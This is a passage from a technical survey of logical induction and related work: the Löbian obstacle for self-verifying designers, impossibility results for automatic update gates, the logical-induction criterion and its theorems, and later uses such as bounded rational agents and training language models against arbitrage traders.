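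The best argument for proof is that errors accumulate. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the system, a thousand rewrites carry a risk of about 0.1%, but a billion will almost certainly ruin it. Testing can rarely establish a failure rate low enough for that many rewrites. Proof could, but only for failures its assumptions cover, so Hibbard's point still stands.

Defenders can also reply that the obstacle limits any designer that verifies itself, whatever its methods. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) supports part of this. The proof of Löb's theorem needs only three principles about provability and a sentence that refers to itself. The standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, contain the same three principles. They also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent, so they become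 contradictory once self-referring sentences are allowed. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

But these logics describe full acceptance, and a designer who accepts being 99.9% sure of a successor does not need the inference that Löb's theorem rules out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that weighs heuristic arguments could trust itself, though nobody yet has a clear picture of how it would work. The obstacle therefore limits only designers who insist on proof in their own theory, a much narrower group than the one described in the reply.

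A different theorem does apply to designers who use tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update in finite time, and proves that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, someone can write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then does something useless if accepted and something good if rejected. Letting the gate make random choices does not help if its chance of error must stay below a third. A gate that requires a proof for each update never accepts a bad one if its proof system is sound, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

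Time limits defeat this trick, because an update that runs the whole gate inside itself exceeds the limit. But they also create a problem that can arise without any trick. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the benchmark, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast and abandons another. After five updates the program scores 5, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten. For software that picks its successors by benchmark, this loss of ability is a more immediate danger than the Löbian obstacle. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting occasionally with a longer limit.

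Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean 4. They cite the Löbian obstacle as related work, but their proofs depend on older computability results. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both the obstacle and the probabilistic result, then uses approximate trust over a limited period instead of exact self-verification. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Löb's theorem directly to a formal model of generative systems that expand over time, and concludes that these systems still cannot achieve unrestricted self-verification.

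Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and four general web searches found no case of anyone training, testing or running a learned system with a tiling construction or the probabilistic truth predicate. The searches used the field's own terms and did not cover news or target deployed systems, so they could have missed a use under another name.

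## Logical induction: the criterion, the algorithm and the theorems

The Löbian obstacle limits a machine that acts only on proofs. A reasoner that cannot wait for an arithmetical claim to be proved or refuted needs a way to judge how likely the claim is. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of PA, and revises those probabilities day by day. They derived its properties from the single condition that no betting strategy that runs in a reasonable amount of time can win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

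### Dutch books and logical omniscience

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell any number of shares that pay $1 if a claim is true, at a price set by her probability for that claim. She assigns 40% to the claim that some distant digit of π is even, and 40% to the claim that it is odd. A bookie buys one share of each from her for 80 cents in total and collects $1 whichever claim is true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in works published in 1931 and 1937, defended the laws of probability by arguing that a reasoner whose prices break those laws exposes herself to a sure loss.

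De Finetti's test is too strict for anyone with limited time. Suppose the same reasoner has never tried to factor 8,051 and prices "8,051 is prime" at 20 cents. A bookie who has noticed that 83 × 97 = 8,051 can sell her the share without any risk of losing. By this test she is irrational just because she hasn't done a calculation. To be safe from every such bookie, she would have to know every logical consequence of what she knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker test. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened it by restricting the bookies. Their reasoner may lose some bets to a bookie who knows more arithmetic, but no efficient bookie may keep winning money from her forever.

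### The criterion

The definition describes a market in which, on each day n, the reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for each sentence φ. She must buy or sell shares of φ at that price, and a share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

A *deductive process* is a list of theorems that only grows, and Dₙ is the finite part available on day n. A typical choice for Dₙ is the set of all theorems that PA can prove in at most n characters.

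A *trader* is a program that writes an order for each day. The order specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, and it can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

Orders must also vary continuously with prices, because a sentence can refer to its own price. Let χ state that the price of χ today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit whatever price the reasoner chose. If orders vary continuously, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can safely choose that price.

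To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, the definition uses *worlds*. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels respect "and", "or" and "not" and if every sentence in Dₙ is true in it. A plausible world may be mathematically impossible. Until the deductive process reaches the fact that 8,051 is composite, some plausible worlds make it prime. If Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader bought on day i (negative for sales), and W(φ) is 1 or 0 according to world W, the trader's net worth in W after day n is

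Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)), summed over all sentences φ and all days i up to n.

A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

### A neglected pattern

Suppose a slow program outputs an even number for every input, but PA cannot prove that it always does. Let φₙ be the claim that the output is even for input n. Each φₙ can be proved by running the program on input n, and the deductive process reaches this proof on day 2n. The market prices every unproved φₙ at 50 cents. A trader buys a share of φ₁ on day 1. Each time the deductive process proves the claim the trader last bought, the trader buys a share of φₙ, where n is the current day.

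| Day | Newly confirmed share | Purchase | Total paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | φ₁ | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | φ₁ | φ₂ | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 4 | φ₂ | φ₄ | $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 8 | φ₄ | φ₈ | $2.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 16 | φ₈ | φ₁₆ | $2.50 | $1.50 | $2.50 |

The trader never risks more than 50 cents, and its net worth rises by 50 cents with each purchase, so it exploits the market. The market can prevent this only by raising its prices. If the price were 90 cents, the trader would still gain 10 cents a share, so the price of φₙ on day n has to approach $1.

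The trader limits its risk by waiting for each confirmation. If the proof of φₙ arrived only on day n², a trader that bought a share every day would have paid $50 for 100 shares by day 100, but the deductive process would have confirmed only ten of the sentences. In some plausible world, the trader would be $40 in debt. This possible debt would keep growing, so the strategy would not count as exploitation even though every share eventually pays out.

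A trader can also profit from sentences that PA will never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences, φ and ψ, such that PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the twenty shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### The algorithm

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and their orders depend on prices that the algorithm has not yet set. The construction begins with a single trader.

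If that trader deals in only one sentence, the algorithm can look for a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. This is harder with many sentences, because the trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order, and replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. Adding shares to prices has no economic meaning, but the rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world.

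The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain over all days is less than $1.

Next, the algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could take the trader's losses beyond b in some plausible world. For example, if a trader with a $5 budget is already down $4 in a plausible world, and today's order could lose another $2 there, the algorithm halves the order. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged.

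The algorithm then needs a list of all efficient traders. Because no general method can determine whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it reaches the time limit set by the polynomial. The resulting list contains every efficient trader at least once.

Finally, the algorithm combines the traders into one "trading firm". Trader number k joins on day k, once with each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the firm multiplies its orders by 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can lose is

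Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars, summed over all k and b.

The algorithm sets its prices against this firm, treating it as the single trader of the first step. Suppose trader number 3 could exploit those prices with a budget of $4. The firm copies the trader's orders at 1/128 of their size, so if the trader's gains were unlimited, the firm's would be too, even after subtracting the $2 that the other traders might lose. But the firm's total gain is less than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

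Parts of this method are older. Defensive forecasting, a technique in statistics, also chooses probabilities that a betting strategy cannot profit from. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who built a learning algorithm out of a prediction market in 2012. The market in logical induction covers every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the market itself.

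### Convergence and coherence

The theorems apply to every market that meets the criterion. Most of the proofs assume that a property fails and then describe a trader that would make unlimited money from the failure.

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one and repeat, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader must never hold more than one share at a time. If it bought ten shares in the first round, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third, its possible losses would have no limit.

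The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The limiting price is 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. If the separate prices added up to 5 cents more than the price of "φ or ψ", a trader could sell φ and ψ, buy "φ or ψ", and keep 5 cents in every plausible world.

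A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. The price cannot approach 0 because a trader with $1 could then buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than $1. Some plausible world always makes the sentence true, so the trader's highest plausible net worth would have no limit.

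Demski published an algorithm in 2012 that was already coherent in the limit. Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee on its own, because a reasoner could satisfy it while giving 100% probability to each of two contradictory claims until it learned the answer.

### Learning ahead of proof

The more distinctive theorems concern the probabilities that the inductor assigns to claims long before they are proved. If an efficient program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long their proofs are. The idea of the proof is to use the trader in the table. The inductor also comes to assign high probability to the claims faster than one a day, because the even-numbered and odd-numbered ones can each be listed efficiently.

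A logical inductor can come to believe a sentence long before it could be proved. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an example in slides that Critch prepared in August 2016. For any computable function f, one can construct sentences G(n) that each state "there is no proof of G(n) in f(n) characters or fewer". Writing down G(n) only requires inserting the number n into a template. If the axioms are consistent, the shortest proof of G(n) has at least f(n) characters, yet the inductor comes to believe G(n) by day n. The slides compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could verify Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas only slowly but came to trust new ones after enough of them had turned out to be right.

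The inductor also learns how claims constrain one another. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The probabilities the inductor gives to the three possible outputs for input n add up to nearly 1 long before it can find the actual output. If they added up to 1.1, a trader could sell one share of each claim for a total of $1.10 and later pay out only $1, because only one of the claims is true.

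If there is no efficient way to predict certain far-off digits of π, the inductor's probability that a given one is a 7 approaches 10%. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and gain an average of 5 cents per share, since about a tenth of the claims come true. The theorem assumes, but does not show, that the traders cannot predict the digits.

### Calibration

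Good forecasters are well calibrated, so about 80% of the claims to which they give 80% probability come true. Calibration is harder to guarantee for logical claims, which may be closely related. Suppose the first claim is true if one unpredictable digit is even, the next ten are all true if a second digit is even, the next hundred if a third is, and so on. A sensible reasoner gives each claim 50%. But each batch is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so if the 1,000 claims in the fourth batch all come true, the reasoner looks badly calibrated.

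The theorem covers any efficient list of claims that the deductive process will eventually settle. The difference between the average price and the fraction of claims that are true comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, even if it never settles down, so if it does settle to a value, that value is 0. If the difference stayed away from 0, the prices would be too high or too low on average from some day onwards, and a trader could keep betting in the opposite direction. The same result holds for any part of the list that a trader can pick out from the prices, such as the claims priced near 80 cents.

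The guarantee is stronger if the inductor gets feedback. If an efficient program can work out whether each selected claim is true before the inductor assigns a probability to the next one, the average error tends to 0.

### Self-knowledge and self-trust

PA can express statements about what programs do, so the inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own prices. If the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents, and not too close to either end, the inductor assigns nearly 100% probability to the sentence stating this. If the price is clearly outside that range, the inductor assigns the sentence nearly 0%. If these probabilities kept being wrong, a trader could profit by checking the actual prices and betting accordingly.

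Slight imprecision in the prices prevents a paradox with sentences about their own price, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". A price well below 80 cents would make the sentence true, so traders would buy it. A price of 80 cents or more would make it false, so they would sell. As n grows, the price converges to 80 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. The probabilistic truth predicate of Christiano and his co-authors relies on similar imprecision, but a logical inductor is also computable.

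The inductor's current probability for a claim is close to what it expects its probability to be on a later day. Suppose it prices φ at 60 cents today but expects a price of 90 cents on day 1,000. A trader buys a share of φ for 60 cents and sells, for 90 cents, a contract that pays φ's price on day 1,000. On that day the trader sells the share for exactly what it owes on the contract, so it keeps 30 cents whatever the price is.

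A stronger theorem concerns trust in particular future beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The inductor's probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low. The exact statement again allows some imprecision, because the inductor should not trust its later belief about a sentence that is true only if that belief is wrong. This trust concerns probabilities and does not require the inference from "provable" to "true" that causes the Löbian obstacle.

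For any computable function f, a logical inductor also becomes nearly certain, by day n, that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. If PA is consistent, each of these claims is a theorem because a finite search can verify it, so the result about lists of theorems applies. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until refuted would do as well on these claims, but the inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories that an efficient program can list, long before anyone could find the contradictions. Its probability for the general statement that PA is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that statement.

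### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Logical inductors can also predict observations. One adds new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, about which the axioms state nothing, and lets each stand for one bit of data. Let P∞(σ) be the limiting probability that the data begin with the string σ, and M(σ) the probability according to the universal semimeasure, a version of Solomonoff's prior over all programs. For some positive constant C,

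P∞(σ) > C × M(σ) for every finite string σ.

The inductor in the limit therefore never gives the actual data less than a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives them.

A related theorem about single sentences shows why simple hypotheses receive a minimum probability. If the shortest program that prints φ has κ bits, and PA does not refute φ, the limiting price of φ is at least a constant times 2^(−κ). A trader can set aside money for each sentence in proportion to 2^(−κ), and the total is finite. If prices could fall below 2^(−κ) by an unlimited factor, this money would buy an unlimited number of shares. Extending the bound to M, which sums the contributions of many programs, takes more work.

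The reverse inequality fails. P∞ gives positive probability to the data spelling out a complete and consistent extension of PA, which decides every sentence, while M gives this event probability zero. A program can approximate M from below, so if M gave the event positive probability, a program with access to random bits would have a positive chance of printing such an extension, which is known to be impossible.

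### What the theorems leave open

Most of the guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to 0, because traders can win only a finite amount in a day. The criterion therefore doesn't limit how bad prices can be on any particular day. Early prices may not give meaningful conditional probabilities. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents while ψ alone costs 1 cent, the usual formula gives φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ, so the definition of conditional probability caps the result at 100%.

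No program can calculate, for every theorem and margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price will stay within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem of PA, which no program can do in every case. One search would look for a proof of φ, while another looked for a margin that φ's price fell outside after the calculated day. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds.

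In the construction, the firm gains less than $1 and the other traders lose at most $2, so trader number 3 can win at most 3 × 128 = $384 with its $4 budget. The same calculation gives 3 × 2⁵⁴ dollars, or about 54 quadrillion, for trader number 50. If only traders that far down the list can detect a pattern, the proof allows the market to misprice it for an extremely long time.

The running time depends on details that the definition leaves unspecified, such as the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, but the search for prices is exhaustive. To test one list of prices, the algorithm checks every combination of true and false for the sentences being traded, and 300 sentences have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

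"Logical Induction" measures its algorithm against seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted or that seemed desirable, and finds that it has twelve. The algorithm is computable and hard to exploit by design, and the other ten properties follow from these two. It does not run efficiently, and it cannot direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. It also lacks a property that Gaifman proposed in 1964, under which a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law becomes certain of the law. This failure was unavoidable, because no computable method can have this property and also be coherent in the limit. It is unclear whether the algorithm has the remaining two properties, one of which is giving sensible answers to questions such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.

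### One deductive process or all of them

The criterion applies to a market and one particular deductive process, so a market can fail it even if it starts with the limiting prices, which every logical inductor should be approaching, and never changes them. This market prices every refutable claim at 0, including claims that have not been refuted yet, so a trader can take one share of each at no cost. If claims appear faster than refutations, the trader holds more and more unrefuted shares, and some plausible world makes them all valuable. The trader's plausible net worth then has no upper limit, so it exploits the market under the definition, even though its shares will never pay out.

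If the criterion were weakened to allow constant prices, someone could satisfy it for a single deductive process by building the right answers into a market that learns nothing. One researcher in the field has argued that Garrabrant and his co-authors should instead have defined a logical inductor as a method that turns any deductive process into prices and meets the criterion for all of them. Their algorithm already does this, since it takes the deductive process as an input. The researcher also recalled an unpublished proof, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, that the original and weaker criteria are equivalent when a method must work for every deductive process, but was unsure whether the proof needed further assumptions.

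This definition seems better. Solomonoff's predictor is interesting because it can learn any computable pattern, and a program with one pattern built in could not replace it. The change would not affect the theorems, which hold for each deductive process separately.

### Publication and checking

In slides dated 6 August 2016, Critch described the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues as forthcoming. The criterion was then called the "Garrabrant induction criterion" and the algorithm "LIA2016". The full paper appeared later that year.

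Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) published a shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. It restates the criterion and main theorems but omits the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the 2016 paper. In it, Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account may be possible.

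The conference version contained no proofs for referees to check, so it adds little assurance that the proofs are correct. The 2016 paper proves five of its main results twice, including convergence, coherence and the theorem about lists of theorems. One proof of each is self-contained, and the other is shorter but relies on more machinery. Having two proofs makes a mistake less likely, but the same people wrote both. The Lean proofs by Duclaux and colleagues concern cooperation between programs, not these results. A sceptical reader can check the central claim, that the algorithm meets the criterion, because its proof takes fewer than ten pages and uses no mathematics more advanced than Brouwer's theorem.

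## What logical induction has been used for

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is too slow to run at any useful size. None of the later work described below runs it or uses a theorem about it in a proof. Some researchers borrowed its central device, a market of programs that no trader can exploit, while others only cited the algorithm or did not mention it.

### From probabilities to decisions

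A logical inductor produces probabilities but doesn't choose actions. An agent could use its probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected value, but Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that this fails, for reasons related to how the agent judges actions it doesn't take. If it never takes an action, it never sees a result that could correct a wrong estimate of that action's value.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) used competing programs to make decisions directly. Their agent faces a series of choices, receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time, and never learns what reward the other options would have given. One choice might be between a guaranteed 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Standard decision theory offers no guidance here except to calculate the digit. Another choice is between a guaranteed ½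 and an option that gives 1 if the agent's own program picks the ½, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was about to pick, and would then prefer the other.

The theory evaluates the agent against a set of hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and in the long run these estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets these conditions a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

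In the second choice, one hypothesis recommends the guaranteed ½ and promises a reward of ½. That option always gives the promised reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least ½, and its average reward must match that estimate. The other option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent ends up taking the ½ almost every time. The contradiction disappears because the criterion never refers to what the other option would have given.

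To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction before each choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money in its account. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. If a hypothesis promises 0.9 for a bet on unpredictable digits of π that returns 0.5 on average, it loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins the auction, and soon cannot afford to bid. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so it eventually gets another chance, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero.

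The auction avoids the inductor's exhaustive search for prices. The agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers, and a second theorem shows that this extra time is necessary except in trivial cases. The agent's guarantees still apply only in the long run. It learns to earn at least as much as any option that an efficient program can show to be safe. It also learns to value unpredictable digits at their average, so it prefers the certain 0.6.

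Two BRIAs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can settle on mutual cooperation even though each tries to maximize only its reward in the current round. Each agent tests hypotheses that recommend defecting by following them in some rounds. If the opponent also defects in those rounds, the agent earns 1 point instead of 3 and never finds that defecting earns more. But the theorem guarantees only that some pairs of BRIAs behave this way. With the payoffs used earlier, it also allows a pair that cooperates in about 1% of rounds, with each agent averaging 1.01 points.

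Oesterheld and colleagues describe their theory as partly inspired by logical induction, from which they take the idea of judging a reasoner against every efficient program. On the scale of uses, this is a borrowed idea, because their proofs would still hold if someone found a mistake in the 2016 paper. Unlike logical induction, their theory does not require a BRIA's estimates to obey the laws of probability, and they leave open whether a stronger criterion could restore this requirement.

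### Claims that no observation settles

The market in logical induction gets its theorems from a chosen theory, such as Peano arithmetic. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but object that it doesn't explain why anyone should trust that theory. They propose a market that pays traders for winning a game.

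Take the claim that a certain program halts on every input. No finite set of trial runs can confirm it, and none can refute it, because a run that seems stuck may still halt later. In the game, a sceptic names an input and a defender replies with a number of steps. Anyone can then run the program for that long and see who wins. A share in the claim is the right to play the defender for $1. (The full rules let players name several numbers at once.)

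The traders are again efficient programs that spend only their own money. The proof that none of them can exploit the market follows the outline of the 2016 proof. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore used an idea and a proof outline from the 2016 paper, but not its theorem.

Their main theorem is that the price of a claim approaches $1 if some program can always win as the defender, and $0 if some program can always win as the sceptic. This seems too strong. In the example, where the claim is that a given program halts on every input, one side always has a winning strategy that a program can carry out. If the claim is true, the defender can run the given program on the sceptic's input until it halts. If it is false, the sceptic can name an input on which it never halts. Since the market's prices are computable, the theorem would make the question of which programs halt on every input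 limit-computable, and logicians have proved that it isn't.

The proof likely has a gap because the rules let a player pass indefinitely, so a trader in a winning position may never collect. The short published proof doesn't cover this case, and the theorem appears to need an extra condition before anyone can build on it. Logical induction is unaffected because its theorems have their own proofs.

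### Arguments in place of track records

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, took a different approach to estimating unproved mathematical claims. Its researchers are looking for a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that estimates a quantity from a set of arguments about it. The procedure treats two quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

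Estimating how often n and n + 2 are both prime shows how this might work. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. Two arguments revise this estimate. The first is that n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 95. The second, about multiples of three, lowers it by a quarter, to about 1 in 127.

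A logical inductor makes estimates by favouring programs that have done well on similar questions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) acknowledges a resemblance between logical induction and heuristic estimation, but calls the inductor's method inductive and its own deductive. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) builds on ARC's earlier paper and names Terence Tao's 2012 heuristic argument for the abc conjecture as perhaps the closest other precedent. ARC's work cites logical induction as an alternative and does not depend on it.

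The approach in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* hasn't replaced logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues produced an algorithm that meets their criterion, whereas that paper listed finding any estimator that meets its requirements as an open problem. The advantage of such an estimator would be that a person could inspect the arguments behind each estimate.

Neither project is yet of much practical use to engineers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and David Krueger, noted that logical induction sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. A theory that did both could make some machine-learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results. Levine suggests another application, still only a proposal, in which a program that has not yet found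 a proof would use a logical inductor to estimate whether its opponent will cooperate.

### Markets inside learning systems

Researchers built learning systems out of internal markets long before 2016. John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s had simple rules bid for influence, and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Eric Baum developed the idea further. In Baum's Hayek machine of 1999, small programs bid for the right to act. The winner paid the previous owner, collected any reward from its action and sold the right to the next bidder. The auction for BRIAs closely resembles this design.

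In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose dividing the state of the world into separate goods, so that each program has to value only the goods it uses. They also prove that a market can reproduce a simple neural network's calculation. The proof gives money only to programs that already contain the network's settings, so it doesn't show that trading would find those settings. They concede that searching large classes of programs is less efficient than backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's settings.

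The paper reports no experiments. It cites logical induction as related work and expresses hope of extending its guarantees to other markets. But the proposed designs derive from work by Holland and Baum and would be largely the same without logical induction.

### Betting against language models

Consistency checks can evaluate forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured such contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The paper tested several language models against ten rules of probability. A pair of forecasts failed if the contradiction was at least as large as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

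OpenAI's o1-mini failed this test on 58% of opposite pairs drawn from forecasting websites. More consistent models also tended to forecast better. On the website questions, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error reached 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities, but was only 0.20 for some other rules. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation for opposite pairs was −0.36.

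Paleka and colleagues then tried to repair GPT-4o mini's forecasts. Their program asked the model several related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent ones a trader would bet on. The repaired forecasts became more consistent under the rules used in the repair, but did not reliably improve under other rules or become more accurate. This is weak support for the hope that pressure from traders will by itself make a forecaster better informed.

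Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the most profitable combination of bets across a whole set of forecasts. They asked fifteen models about stock returns. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A trader who split a stake of 1 equally among bets on each of the two ranges and a bet against the combined range would gain 0.011 whatever happened.

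The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while forecasting errors varied by only about 10%. The models ranked in largely the same order on both measures. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

### A trader as a training adversary

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models against such traders. The paper is a single-author preprint that no outside expert has refereed. It proposes that a model understands a vocabulary to the extent that these traders cannot make a guaranteed profit from its answers. Each trader may combine only a few related statements in one bet, with a total stake of 1. The limit on statements serves the same purpose as the limit on running time in logical induction. Checking a large set of probabilities for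 every possible contradiction is intractable, but checking pairs and triples takes little compute.

A short theorem shows why ordinary training might leave contradictions in a model. Suppose one author always asserts a claim, another always denies it, and each writes three quarters of the time in their own style and the rest in the other's. A model that predicts their combined writings perfectly will give the claim a 75% probability in the first author's style and 25% in the second's. A trader can buy a share in the claim at 25 cents in one style, sell it at 75 in the other, and keep 50 cents whether or not the claim is true. Training on more of this text doesn't remove the contradiction, because the model already predicts the text correctly. But someone who asks the model a question may choose a style for reasons unrelated to the claim, and that choice will still change the probability the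 model gives.

Dragonevskiy first measured three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. He had decided in advance to end the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024, which met his condition for stopping. He accepted this result for contradictions within a single question format, then looked for other contradictions that did not show up in the median.

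Dragonevskiy found the contradictions by comparing a Russian yes/no question with an English true/false question about the same statement. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked was 0.15 for the smallest model, 0.02 for the 3-billion Qwen model and 0.06 for the largest. The trader divides its stake between the two answers, so a profit of 0.15 means that the answers differed by 30 percentage points on average. The largest model's contradictions were mostly about mountain heights and river lengths, which it had not learned well. Because Dragonevskiy chose this comparison after seeing the data, he wrote down new criteria before each of the main training experiments.

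In the first of these, he fine-tuned the smallest model on simple facts and added a penalty equal to the trader's profit. For a statement and its negation, the profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. The median profit was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 after the same training without it. However, two of the four runs collapsed. A model can prevent every such trader from profiting by giving all statements a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme answers that agree with one another but not with the facts. Paleka and colleagues had already warned that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several consistency checks.

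The next experiment added a calibration term, which penalises the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth for statements whose truth is known. Later, Dragonevskiy also trained models with the calibration term but no trader, to separate the two effects:

| Guaranteed profit | Before training | Facts only | Facts and calibration | Facts, calibration and trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
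| Statement and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same statement in two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

By itself, the calibration term reduced the errors with negation, because training a model to rate a statement true and its negation false pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Only the trader's penalty reduced contradictions between formats. With both terms, accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training on facts only. Eight of the ten runs met the test for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

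The penalty had similar effects on Phi-3.5-mini, which is from another model family. Results were less stable with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy. A follow-up with different settings avoided the collapse, but it included only two runs per setting.

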